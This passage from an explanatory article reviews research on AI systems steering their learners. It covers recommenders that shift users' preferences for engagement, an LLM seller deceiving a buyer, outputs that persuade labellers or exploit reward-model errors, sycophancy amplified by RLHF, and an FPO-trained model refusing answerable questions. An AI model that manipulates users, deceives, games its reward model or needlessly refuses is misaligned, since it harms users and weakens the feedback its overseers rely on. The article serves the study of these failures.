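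$$R_t = r_t-\lambda\, d(\theta_t,\ \theta_t^{\text{base}})$$

where $r_t$ is the task reward, $\theta_t$ is the learner's state under the system, $\theta_t^{\text{base}}$ is the baseline, $d$ is a distance between the two, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty.

Take Bob and the conspiracy content. Let the baseline be Bob left alone, and let the system pay $\lambda$ after every step that leaves him a conspiracy theorist. Over $H$ steps, showing him the content every time earns $100H-200-\lambda H$, and leaving him alone earns $10H$. Leaving him alone is therefore better when

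$$\lambda>90-\frac{200}{H}$$

Over three steps, a penalty weight of 24 is enough to stop the system from influencing Bob, but over ten steps the weight has to exceed 70. A weight of 90 works for any number of steps. The objective still includes the gain from influencing Bob, and the penalty only outweighs it. The same weight would also stop Diana's AI trainer from giving her the nudges she comes to welcome, because her rewards are identical to Bob's.

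### What to measure

Developers usually care most about preferences, which nobody can observe directly. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, suggest comparing the choices a person would probably make in a fixed situation with and without the system. If the developer represents preferences as a list of numbers, Euclidean distance can measure the difference. For probabilities over choices, the developer can use a measure of how far two distributions differ, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

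Because beliefs can be true or false, a penalty can be based on how far they move from the truth instead of how much they change. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compares the two measures. Suppose a buyer starts with even odds on each of five yes-or-no questions about a house. An honest seller convinces the buyer of the right answers, and a dishonest seller convinces the buyer of the wrong ones. The buyer's beliefs change by a total of 2.5 in both cases, but their distance from the truth falls by 2.5 with the honest seller and rises by 2.5 with the dishonest one. When 20 people rated 60 dialogues for deception, their ratings correlated at 0.79 with movement away from the truth and at 0.74 with the size of the change. This approach doesn't extend to tastes, which have no true value to measure from.

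The distance should also keep growing as the change gets bigger. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested a measure based on how hard it is to get back to the baseline. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so breaking a hundred vases gets the same penalty as breaking one. Under a penalty like that, a system that had irreversibly changed a person a little could go on changing them with no further penalty. Their alternative averages the loss of reachability over every state the agent could otherwise have reached, so the penalty rises with the number of options lost.

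Even a distance that tracks the size of a change can fail to reflect how harmful the change is. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose AI controller is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. The controller will choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless waste. A penalty on the total change in someone's opinions would have the same flaw, since it would penalise a small push towards self-harm less than a thorough education.

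### Choosing the baseline

The learner's starting state is the easiest baseline to record, but using it gives the system an incentive to keep the learner from changing. Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world to demonstrate the problem. A dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person, and the agent only has to reach a goal square. Without a penalty, the agent mostly left the sushi alone. With a penalty for lost options relative to the starting state, it took the sushi off the belt, because the person eating it would have been an irreversible change.

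The same thing can happen with tastes. Suppose a listener is about to lose interest in opera and take up jazz, for reasons unrelated to her music service. The service earns 10 points a step from either taste, so it has no reason to interfere. Now suppose it loses 3 points for every step on which her taste differs from her original one. If she turns to jazz, the service earns only 7 points a step, so a week of heavy opera promotion will raise its total if it keeps her taste from changing.

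This is the main difference between adding a penalty and removing the incentive. If the developer instead scored the service as if she still liked opera, the service would gain nothing by preventing the change. Farquhar and colleagues also distinguish an agent that has no intention of affecting a state from one that tries to keep the state constant.

A penalty has the advantage of covering side effects. In simulations, accurate recommendations changed what users liked even when they were scored against the users' unchanged tastes. A penalty would lower the system's score for that change.

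If the baseline is what would have happened without the system, it includes the listener's move to jazz, so the move incurs no penalty. But the system then has a reason to keep her on the course the developer forecast, and it might resist a change the forecast missed, such as one prompted by a new friend.

This baseline can also reward the system for undoing its good work. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' grid worlds, an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Since the vase would have broken without the agent, several versions of the penalty led it to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A tutoring program rewarded for a test result could similarly reduce its penalty by confusing the student after the test.

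Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by resetting the baseline at every step to what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. The agent is penalised once for each change, and reversing the change later doesn't cancel the penalty. To catch delayed effects, the developer has to project forward both what happens if the agent acts and what happens if it does nothing, since an article that starts someone towards extremism may change little on the day they read it. Lindner and colleagues object that some reversals are desirable. Under this baseline, an assistant that has misled someone would be penalised again for correcting the mistake.

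Doing nothing may not be a sensible baseline, as in Lindner and colleagues' example of an AI system driving a car on a motorway. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor. They also note that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when someone's current path involves addiction or violence, because the system may need to change that path.

### Setting the weight

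The penalty's weight has to be large enough to outweigh the gain from manipulation and small enough to let the system do its job. Suppose an assistant can give a plain answer worth 10 points that changes the user by one unit, or a manipulative answer worth 18 points that changes them by two. Saying nothing earns zero. The plain answer is best only if the weight is between 8 and 10 points per unit of change.

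Lindner and colleagues describe the common practice of starting with a high weight and lowering it until the system behaves as desired, and warn that this can skip over the useful range. In this example, a developer who tried 16, then 11, then 6 would go straight from an assistant that says nothing to one that manipulates. If the manipulative answer were worth 25 points, no weight would work, because manipulation would score more points per unit of influence than honest help. The developer would need a distance measure that penalises manipulation more than an equally large change brought about honestly.

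A developer can instead set a hard limit on the distance. The strictest limit requires the learner's preferences to develop exactly as they would have without the system. Carroll and colleagues applied that rule to the examples in their 2024 paper, including Bob's, and found that doing nothing was the only optimal policy in most of them.

### Predicting preference shifts before deployment

An earlier paper by some of the same researchers turns the general form into a working method for recommender systems. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, want developers to estimate how a new recommender would change its users before anyone uses it. Their method has four stages:

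1. **Learn how preferences change.** The developer starts with logs of what previous recommenders showed each user and what the user chose. A neural network reads a user's history and outputs a probability distribution over their preferences at the next step. A fixed formula, the choice model, converts those preferences into predicted choices. Training adjusts the network until the predictions match the recorded choices.
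2. **Simulate the new recommender.** The network estimates a user's preferences, the new recommender selects some items, and the program draws a simulated choice. It adds that choice to the history and repeats the process. Averaging many runs gives a forecast.
3. **Compare the forecast with "safe shifts".** These are ways of changing that the developer trusts not to be especially harmful. The list is bound to be incomplete, so the comparison will also flag some harmless changes.
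4. **Train with the penalty.** The network stands in for users while reinforcement learning trains the recommender, which pays for departing from the safe shifts.

Carroll and colleagues use two safe shifts. One is no change from the user's initial preferences, which they call very crude. The other is "natural preference shifts", the changes that would occur under a recommender that picks items at random. Their ideal would be the changes people would make if they could see all the content and fully controlled their own development. Random recommendations are a practical substitute that at least removes the recommender's choices.

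The method represents an item as a vector $x$ and a user's preferences as a vector $u$, and the value of the user's engagement with the item is their product, $x\cdot u$. The distance between the preferences a recommender induces, $u^\pi_t$, and a safe shift, $u^{\text{safe}}_t$, is

$$D=\sum_t \mathbb E\big[x_t\cdot u^\pi_t-x_t\cdot u^{\text{safe}}_t\big]$$

In words, it is how much more the changed user values the chosen items than the same person would have valued them after a safe shift. Subtracting this distance from total engagement, with weight $\nu_1$ for the initial preferences $u_0$ and $\nu_2$ for the natural ones $u^{\text{nat}}_t$, gives

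$$\sum_t\mathbb E\big[(1-\nu_1-\nu_2)\,x_t\cdot u^\pi_t+\nu_1\,x_t\cdot u_0+\nu_2\,x_t\cdot u^{\text{nat}}_t\big]$$

The penalised objective is a weighted sum of three scores, which Carroll and colleagues weighted equally. The changed user chooses the items for all three, including the two that look like counterfactual scores. A user whose tastes have moved will tend to pick items that their initial self would rate lower, so the recommender can raise its score by keeping the user's tastes near the safe ones.

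### What the penalty costs

Carroll and colleagues simulated all the users in their experiments, which let them check the estimates against true preferences. They represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle, starting near 130°. Users behaved more predictably around 80° and most predictably around 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them to 270°. With random recommendations, most users drifted towards 80°. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement drove them towards 270° instead, and a myopic one did the same less strongly.

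The network learned from 7,500 interaction histories of ten steps each. It estimated preferences almost as well as a calculation given an exact model of how the simulated users changed. Its accuracy held up fairly well when the researchers gave it a somewhat wrong choice model. The wrong model also predicted the recorded choices less well, a warning sign that a developer could see in real data.

The table gives total engagement for the long-term recommenders, as valued by three versions of the same users. Half of the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, and half on the network's imitation of them. All the scores use the users' true preferences.

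| Training | Preferences the system induced | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True users, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| True users, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| Learned model, no penalty | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 |
| Learned model, penalty | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |

With true users, the penalty lowered engagement by 2.21 points, or about 30%, but raised the value of the recommendations by 6.29 points as judged by users' initial preferences. A company that measures only engagement would see only the loss. But the 7.49 points of engagement without the penalty came from users whom the recommender had made easier to please, and who would initially have valued the same items at roughly nothing.

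With the learned model, the penalty reduced engagement by only 0.92 points, or 14%. The loss looks smaller partly because the unpenalised recommender had trained on an imperfect imitation of its users and so achieved less engagement to begin with. For the myopic recommender trained on true users, the penalty raised engagement from 5.71 to 6.20. The penalty's effect on engagement therefore depends on the system, and presumably on the weights, for which Carroll and colleagues report only one setting.

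The penalised recommenders trained on the sum itself, so their large gains in it are weaker evidence than they appear. The users' final preferences, which stayed closer to the safe shifts, are better evidence. The researchers deliberately chose a setting where long-term training would lead to manipulation, so the results don't show how often manipulation happens in practice.

### A test with language models

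Abdulhai and colleagues applied a similar idea to conversation. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model, to play a seller persuading a buyer to view a house. Another language model played the buyer, and they used a language model to estimate the buyer's beliefs after each turn. They penalised the seller according to how far the buyer's beliefs moved away from the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1.

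| Seller | Task reward | Movement away from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Standard instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Trained only for task reward, with KTO | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Trained for task reward and against deception, with KTO | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Trained only against deception, with PPO | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Abdulhai and colleagues emphasise the 78% drop from 0.49 to 0.11, which came with a fall in task reward from 0.53 to 0.40. But the seller in the last row trained on the penalty alone, so that result doesn't show how a penalty trades off against a task. The two rows for KTO, which like PPO is a training algorithm, make a better comparison. Adding the penalty there reduced deception by about a third and left task reward essentially unchanged. Task reward was already at 0.40 without the penalty, so the penalty can't explain the fall from the original model's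 0.52. The scores varied a lot between conversations, with standard deviations of around 0.2. The buyer was also a language model playing a trusting person, and it may not react as a person would.

### How penalties fail

A system can avoid some penalties by moving the learner slowly. Suppose the baseline restarts at every step and the penalty is the square of the distance moved. Shifting someone by one unit in a single step incurs a penalty of 1, but doing it in a hundred equal steps incurs a total of only 0.01. If the developer ignores shifts below some threshold, and each step is below it, the slow route incurs no penalty at all. Kanwal and Tran propose comparing the person with a baseline that runs from the beginning without restarting, and limiting both the gap at any moment and the sum of the gaps over the whole period. If the gap grows by 0.01 a step, it reaches 1 after a hundred steps,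 and the gaps add up to 50.5.

However, their formula compares average preferences. A system that was equally likely to push a person to either of two opposite extremes could leave the average unchanged and incur no penalty. Comparing the full range of likely outcomes would detect this influence. Lindner and colleagues recommend comparing probabilities for a different reason. When small actions have large and unpredictable consequences, any single predicted course will differ from the baseline whatever the system does.

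The penalty also misses influence along dimensions that the distance doesn't measure. In the circular model of preferences, suppose the user picks an item at 90°. Their preferences are now at 60°, and the safe shift would have put them at 120°. Both positions are 30° from the item, so both value it equally and the distance is zero, even though they are 60° apart. Likewise, a penalty on preferences doesn't discourage a system from making someone misinformed or dependent, unless this shows up in their preferences. Kanwal and Tran add separate limits for other dimensions, including a rule that a system must not increase a person's factual errors. These limits cover only the kinds of influence that the developer thought to list.

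Another weakness is that earlier systems may already have shaped the users whose behaviour the baseline is forecast from, so their influence becomes part of the baseline. Carroll and colleagues address this by training another network to estimate what each user was like when they joined, then simulating forward from there under random recommendations. These reconstructions were generally less accurate than their other estimates. They also go back only as far as the logs, so they can't remove the influence of anything the person used before then.

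Training can exploit errors in the model of the learner. The recommender trained on the learned model without a penalty had a true combined score of 3.36, but the model estimated 7.17. Most of the error was in the score for natural preferences, which the model estimated at 1.48 when the true figure was −1.83. Exploitation during training can't fully explain the error, because the model also overrated the unpenalised recommender trained on true users, at 8.91 against 6.33. Both recommenders led users into states that were probably rare in the logs. The model's estimates were much closer to the true scores for the penalised recommenders, and it still ranked them above the unpenalised ones in every comparison.

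Carroll and colleagues hope that logs from many different recommenders would make the model more reliable. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a large penalty to trigger a request for feedback from the system's designer. This would help when the model predicts a large shift, but not when it misclassifies a harmful shift as safe.

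## Accounting for influence when the learner is a reward model

Many AI systems get their reward from another model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people judge a language model's outputs. Developers train a reward model to predict those judgements, then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. They often repeat the cycle, refitting the reward model on judgements of the latest outputs. This makes the reward model a learner too, since the language model's outputs affect what it learns in the next round.

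Standard training ignores the language model's influence on the reward model. While the language model trains, the algorithm treats the reward model's parameters as constants, which amounts to a stop-gradient on their future values. This is just how the usual algorithms work, and it wasn't intended as a safeguard. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that ignoring this influence makes the system worse, and they propose accounting for it.

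### The steering term

Gauthier and colleagues treat the cycle as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The language model leads, with parameters $\theta$, and the reward model follows, with parameters $\phi$. If developers train the reward model nearly to convergence each time, it reaches the best fit to the judgements of whatever outputs $\theta$ produces. Call that fit $\phi^*(\theta)$. The language model's objective $J$ is its average score, minus a penalty for straying too far from a reference model. Once the follower's response counts, the quantity to maximise is

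$$F(\theta)=J(\theta,\ \phi^*(\theta))$$

and its gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla F=\underbrace{\nabla_\theta J}_{\text{policy term}}+\underbrace{\Big(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\Big)^{\mathsf T}\nabla_\phi J}_{\text{parameter-steering term}}$$

Ordinary training uses only the policy term. The parameter-steering term corresponds to LOLA's shaping term, but it covers a full retraining of the reward model instead of a single learning step. Like the shaping term, it multiplies how much the system can change the learner by how much the system would gain from that change. Without it, the system is in much the same position as a LookAhead agent, which gets no credit for changing the learner's next step.

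To work out which outputs move the reward model, Gauthier and colleagues use influence functions. These come from statistics and measure how a model's fitted parameters would change if one training example counted slightly more. For an output $y$ with training loss $\ell$, the influence is

$$\mathcal I(y)=-H^{-1}\,\nabla_\phi\,\ell(y;\phi^*)$$

The gradient shows which way the example moves the parameters. $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the whole training loss, measures how much the rest of the data limit that movement.

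For example, suppose a reward model has one parameter, $\phi$, which is the score it gives every output, and developers fit it by minimising half the squared error. The best fit is the average label, say 6. An output labelled 9 has an influence of 3, so giving it 1% extra weight raises the average by about 0.03.

Gauthier and colleagues prove that the steering term has the same form as an ordinary policy gradient. A developer can therefore fold it into the reward, which gives what they call the effective reward:

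$$\tilde r(y)=r_{\phi^*}(y)+\langle \bar g,\ \mathcal I(y)\rangle$$

Here $\bar g$ is the direction in which changing the reward model's parameters would raise the system's average score fastest. An output earns a bonus if training on it moves the reward model in that direction, and a penalty if it moves the model the opposite way. In the one-parameter example, the output with a label of 9 has a reward of 6 and a bonus of 3, so its effective reward is 9. Standard training would give every output the same reward of 6, so the system would have nothing to learn from, whereas a system that accounts for the retraining maximises the labels.

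This formula does not require the labels to be true. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that an output receives a bonus if it pushes the reward model towards overrating it, and that a higher value of the objective does not necessarily mean better outputs. They argue for restoring the term because of where reward models tend to go wrong.

### Alignment collapse

A reward model is most reliable on the kinds of output for which it has many judgements. Training a system to score highly rewards the reward model's errors along with real quality, so the system shifts towards outputs that the reward model overrates. These are often unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Retraining the reward model may fix those errors, but by then the system is exploiting others. Gauthier and colleagues use the term "alignment collapse" for the resulting failure, in which the system exploits the reward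 model's blind spots and retraining on the outputs reinforces the errors.

Gauthier and colleagues analyse a simple case in which more labels can fail to help. The reward model multiplies each feature of an output by a weight and adds up the results. The system's best output then always points in the direction of the current weights. Retraining on that output changes the length of the weights but never their direction, so the system never produces the evidence that would reveal a better direction. The paper proves that, under some conditions on the learning rates, the system settles past the best point even along this fixed direction. If we leave out weight decay, a routine shrinking of the parameters, the reward model's score for this final output is exactly right, so more labels for it would change nothing.

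A stop-gradient was attractive in the earlier cases because it removed the system's reward for changing a person. Here the developer wants the learner to change, since a reward model is only useful if it becomes more accurate. A stop-gradient would remove the system's reward for improving the reward model, along with any penalty for making it less accurate.

### A correction that depends on the label

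The proposed remedy, foresighted policy optimization or FPO, adds the steering term to the objective with a weight $\gamma$. Computing the term exactly would mean inverting a matrix with one row for every trainable parameter of the reward model. Gauthier and colleagues therefore ignore the curvature, use the reward model's current parameters, and count only how training on an output would change the score of that same output. With a squared-error loss, this gives the "relaxed" correction

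$$-\gamma\,\big(r(y)-U(y)\big)\,\lVert\nabla_\phi r(y)\rVert^2$$

where $U(y)$ is what the output is really worth. The squared gradient norm measures how strongly training on the output changes its own score. Overrated outputs lose reward and underrated outputs gain it.

Suppose the weight is 0.5 and the squared gradient norm is 2 for every output, so the error is multiplied by 1. The reward model gives output A a score of 8 when it is worth 5, and output B a score of 5 when it is worth 6. Under standard training, the system would choose A. The correction lowers A's score to 5 and raises B's to 6, so the system chooses B. With a weight below 0.375, it would still choose A.

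In practice, though, the correction has to use the label somebody gives an output rather than what the output is worth. Suppose A sways the human labeller, perhaps through flattery, and gets a label of 10 although it is still worth 5. Its corrected score is now $8-(8-10)=10$, and the system chooses A.

Standard training would also have chosen A, so the correction doesn't help in this case, but it can do harm in others. For example, an output C might currently score 4 and be worth 3, but would persuade the labeller to give it a 10.

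| Output | Score now | Real worth | Label | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest labeller | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A, labeller won over | 8 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| C, labeller won over | 4 | 3 | 10 | 10 |

Under standard training, B scores higher than C, by 5 to 4. With the correction, C scores higher, by 10 to 6, because the system gets credit for persuading the labeller before the reward model has learned to reward persuasion. Standard training would have the same problem later if the system happened to produce C and the reward model learned from the inflated label, but the current reward does not favour C over B.

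The formula suggests when to cut the channel, though this is an inference that Gauthier and colleagues do not report. Foresight helps when learning moves the learner towards the truth, and harms when the system can shape the learner's teachers. Cutting the channel does harm when the labels are accurate but the reward model is too limited to correct all of its own errors.

The two cases involve different links in the causal diagram. One runs from the labels to the reward model, and the other from the system's outputs to the labeller's state of mind. A developer could in principle keep the system's credit for the first link and remove its credit for the second, for instance by using outside labellers, like the dietitian reviewing Alice's conversations. However, an output could still persuade these labellers as they read it.

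### The ten-dimensional simulation

In Gauthier and colleagues' main simulation, an output is a point in a ten-dimensional space. Its true worth peaks at 10 at one location and falls in every direction from there. The reward model is a neural network with two layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 rounds, the system takes 15 training steps, and the reward model then trains on the latest 50 labelled outputs, five of them new.

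With standard training, the system first moved towards the peak and then drifted away from it. With the relaxed correction, it settled close to the peak. The pattern held across five random seeds. But the relaxed correction contains the true worth of each output, which reaches standard training only through the reward model, so some of the advantage may come from better information rather than foresight. However, Gauthier and colleagues report similar gains from a version that leaves out the true worth.

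They also varied the reward model while still training the system in the standard way. Enlarging the reward model's two layers to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse. Keeping every labelled example since the start also brought the system near the peak, but lengthening the memory from 1 example to 500 did not reliably help. All of these runs omitted the same steering term, so omitting it doesn't inevitably cause collapse. This conclusion is weaker than the paper's general claims about standard RLHF.

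Evidence from language models also suggests that collapse isn't inevitable. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied repeatedly retraining a reward model and then optimising against it. Overoptimisation, where a system exploits quirks of its reward model, decreased from round to round. Pooling the preference data from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. A small amount of overoptimisation remained after four rounds with every method the researchers tried.

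Another fix is to change how the reward model is trained. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out that a reward model fitted to a system's earlier outputs can mislead the current system even with unlimited data. Their method retrains the reward model with extra weight on examples that the current system is more likely to produce than its earlier version was. This keeps the reward model up to date without rewarding the system for influencing it, which may be safer if the labellers are easily swayed.

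### The test with Llama

For a test with language, Gauthier and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model. A frozen copy of the same model, which they call the oracle, stood in for human judges. In each of 500 rounds, the system wrote eight short answers to a prompt, and the algorithm picked one and trained the system to make that answer more likely. The reward model then updated on the oracle's comparison of that answer with a reference answer.

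Standard training picked the answer with the highest reward-model score. FPO picked the one with the highest corrected score, and came in two versions:

- The relaxed version used the oracle's preferences to work out how much the reward model overrated each candidate.
- The "lookahead" version estimated this without the oracle, from how the reward model's preferences had shifted in its latest update. Despite the name, it is the opposite of LookAhead, since it restores a shaping term.

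In about 93% of cases, the estimate matched the oracle on whether the reward model was overrating or underrating an answer. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained systems' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.22% |
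| Lookahead FPO against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.63% |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.78% |

The second row matters most to a developer, who won't have an oracle. It is also the fairer comparison, because relaxed FPO consulted the oracle about all eight candidates before choosing, while standard training used the oracle's judgment only of the answer already picked. The lookahead version's lead is modest. On the 758 factual questions, the lead was statistically significant with a one-sided test ($p=0.037$) but wouldn't have been at the usual 5% level with a two-sided one. On the 59 adversarial questions, the lookahead version won 21 and lost 17, which could easily be chance. Each system also came from a single training run, so these tests don't measure how much the result would change with another random seed.

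Gauthier and colleagues also tried a cruder penalty, adapted for comparisons between pairs of answers, that drops the estimate of overrating and penalizes only the squared gradient. Like the penalties on preference shift, it mostly discourages influence whether or not the influence is good. It won 140 comparisons against standard training, lost 135 and tied 542. A different model, Llama-3.3-70B, judged that round, and with the same judge relaxed FPO won 188 and lost 144. The improvement apparently came from estimating which way the reward model was wrong.

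General ability seems to have suffered little. All three systems scored about 49% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. But the sample answers suggest that relaxed FPO made the system less helpful. When asked to complete the name of a federal state in the Gulf that begins with "United", the system with standard training gave the right answer, while the one with relaxed FPO replied that it had no information. It also declined to say whether any common vaccines permanently modify DNA, though none do. Gauthier and colleagues selected these examples, so the examples don't show how often this happened. But they had told the judge to punish confident falsehoods, which a system can avoid by declining to answer.

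### What the derivation assumes

The derivation requires the reward model's training loss to be strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Otherwise, the reward model may not have a single best response to the system's outputs. The assumption failed at all 81 points that Gauthier and colleagues checked during a run of the ten-dimensional simulation. They also found that the correction pointed in nearly the same direction with or without the curvature, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956 (1 is perfect agreement). This supports their shortcut of leaving out the curvature, but it doesn't justify the derivation, because both versions rely on it.

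The language test was small in other ways too. Training used answers of at most 32 tokens and updated only the last layer of the reward model. The oracle's "preference" was the probability the frozen model assigned to a piece of text, within some limits, so an answer counted as good if it resembled what an untrained copy of the system might generate.

For the question of human influence, the most important limitation is that the oracle's standards were the same in round 500 as in round 1, whatever the system wrote. A fixed oracle may have quirks that a system can exploit, but the system cannot gradually change the oracle's standards. The experiment therefore tests foresight only under the condition most favourable to it.

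### Teachers who change

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, make this point directly. They note that Gauthier and colleagues model a changing reward model around a fixed human preference, and they let the preference move as well. In each round of their model, a generator offers users several outputs, the users pick one according to their current tastes, and the generator retrains on what they picked. The users' preferences $w$ then drift towards the average features of the new outputs, $\bar\varphi$:

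$$w_{t+1}=(1-\beta)\,w_t+\beta\,\bar\varphi_{t+1}$$

If the generator trains only on its own selected outputs, any kind of output with a large enough head start takes over, and the users' tastes settle on it too. Wei and colleagues prove that the system reaches the same stable mixture wherever it starts if a large enough share of each round's training data comes from a fixed outside source.

An experiment tested this with an image generator, ten classes of small photographs and simulated users. When the users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats became dominant instead. When real photographs made up 90% of each training batch, the classes kept nearly equal shares with either starting preference.

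The experiment is weaker evidence about changing preferences than it looks. With a drift rate $\beta$ of 0.01, the starting preference still carried about 82% of the weight after 20 rounds. Most of the collapse came from the generator converging on what its users already liked. The proof also doesn't cover the successful runs. At their settings, its condition would allow less than one part in ten billion of the training data to come from the generator, whereas the experiment used 10%. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is a worst case and that larger shares can work in practice.

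In their model, preferences can drift even when the generator gets no credit for changing them, as in the recommendation simulation. Adding foresight to such a system would make matters worse if it gave the generator credit for users' later choices, because the generator would then be rewarded for making their tastes easier to satisfy.

Labels can also be wrong without any lasting change in the labeller. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses what happens when annotators are biased towards answers that agree with a user's stated belief. This bias can lead the reward model to score agreeable answers higher on average, and optimisation then makes the system agree more often. In the paper's computational experiments, such reward gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration tested. The paper also derives the smallest change to the reward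 that stops sycophancy from increasing, which is a penalty on agreement. FPO would not supply this penalty, and if annotators overrate agreement by more than the reward model has yet learned to, its correction would instead reward the system for agreeing.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) traces how a temporary but systematic shift in the raters' state could pass through the reward model into the system's behaviour. Suppose the shift raises one answer's reward relative to another's by $\Delta r$, and the penalty for departing from the reference model has strength $\lambda$. For an ideally optimised system, the odds of giving the first answer instead of the second are multiplied by $e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$. A small change in the raters can therefore change the system a lot. With a shift of 0.2 and a strength of 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4.

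Wei and colleagues' fixed photographs and the pooled labels in the reward-model studies both reduce the share of the learner's training data that comes from the system's current outputs, and so reduce the system's ability to steer the learner in any direction. In the one-parameter reward model above, if only a tenth of the labels concerned current outputs, the bonus for an output with a given gap between its label and the average would also shrink to a tenth. The developer can do this without knowing whether the labellers are reliable, but the reward model will also be slower to learn from honest judgements of anything new. Older data, like a baseline, may also carry the influence of earlier systems.

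## Keeping teaching and other influence that people want

Developers retrain a reward model because they want it to change, and students go to a tutor because they want to change themselves. The remedies for manipulation all reduce what an AI system gains by changing the learner, and in their basic forms they treat education and manipulation the same way.

### A hint or an answer

Suppose a student asks a tutoring program for help with a fractions problem. The developer scores the student's work today and their unaided work on a similar problem next week. If the program gives the answer, the student scores 1.0 today and 0.2 next week, the same as if they had learned nothing. If it gives a hint, the student scores 0.6 today and 0.9 next week.

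| What the objective counts | Answer | Hint | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both weeks | 1.2 | 1.5 | Hint |
| Both weeks, with the student's knowledge held fixed | 1.2 | 0.8 | Answer |
| Today only | 1.0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| Both weeks, with a penalty of weight 0.3 on the change in knowledge | 1.2 | 1.29 | Hint |
| Both weeks, with a penalty of weight 0.6 on the change in knowledge | 1.2 | 1.08 | Answer |

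The hint raises next week's score by 0.7 and lowers today's by 0.4, a net gain of 0.3. A penalty on the 0.7 gain in knowledge outweighs that net gain once its weight exceeds 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43.

A stop-gradient has the same effect through the derivative. Suppose the program gives a hint with probability $h$ and trains on an accurate model of how the student learns. Its expected score is

$$(1-0.4h)+(0.2+0.7h)$$

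Giving more hints changes the objective with a slope of −0.4 through today's work and +0.7 through the predicted learning, so training makes hints more common. If the developer detaches the predicted learning from the gradient, only the −0.4 remains, and the program learns to give answers instead. Agents in the prisoner's dilemma lost tit-for-tat in the same way.

### Help now and learning later

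Experiments with students suggest that this conflict is common, though not inevitable. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 with nearly a thousand high school students practising mathematics. One version, GPT Base, resembled ordinary ChatGPT, and the other, GPT Tutor, had prompts designed to protect learning. Grades on the practice problems rose by 48% with GPT Base and 127% with GPT Tutor. When the researchers took the tools away, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had access. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented this harm.

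A developer who looked only at practice grades would therefore have preferred GPT Base to no help, but would also have preferred GPT Tutor to GPT Base. So even a short-term score can rank the better teacher higher.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with adults recruited online. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with the solutions, and then lost it without warning. Both groups finished with three problems that they had to solve alone:

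| Experiment | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated with a pretest | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The second experiment is better evidence because it fixed a problem with the first one's screening, which may have left more weak participants in the AI group. After the fix, the gap in problems solved fell to six points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

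In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked the AI for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems without it. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had the AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the hints may not explain the difference. Even if they do, they only kept people from doing worse. The sessions lasted only about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so the experiment didn't measure what people would remember a week later.

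AI can also improve learning without making students noticeably happier. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) asked instructors to design AI tools for their own classes, such as coaches that question students and simulated clients for students to interview. Some classes got the tools immediately and others a term later. Across 7,200 students, the tools raised scores on AI-free exams by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations, depending on the method of analysis. The estimated effects on satisfaction and engagement were slightly negative but not detectably different from zero.

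A company choosing between tutoring programs by course ratings would have had little reason to keep these. But when Li and colleagues surveyed students who had used the tools, those who said the AI had improved their education outnumbered those who said it had made it worse by 16 to 1. Fewer than half the students replied, but asking people directly about their learning may give a developer a better signal than general satisfaction.

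### What a longer objective gains

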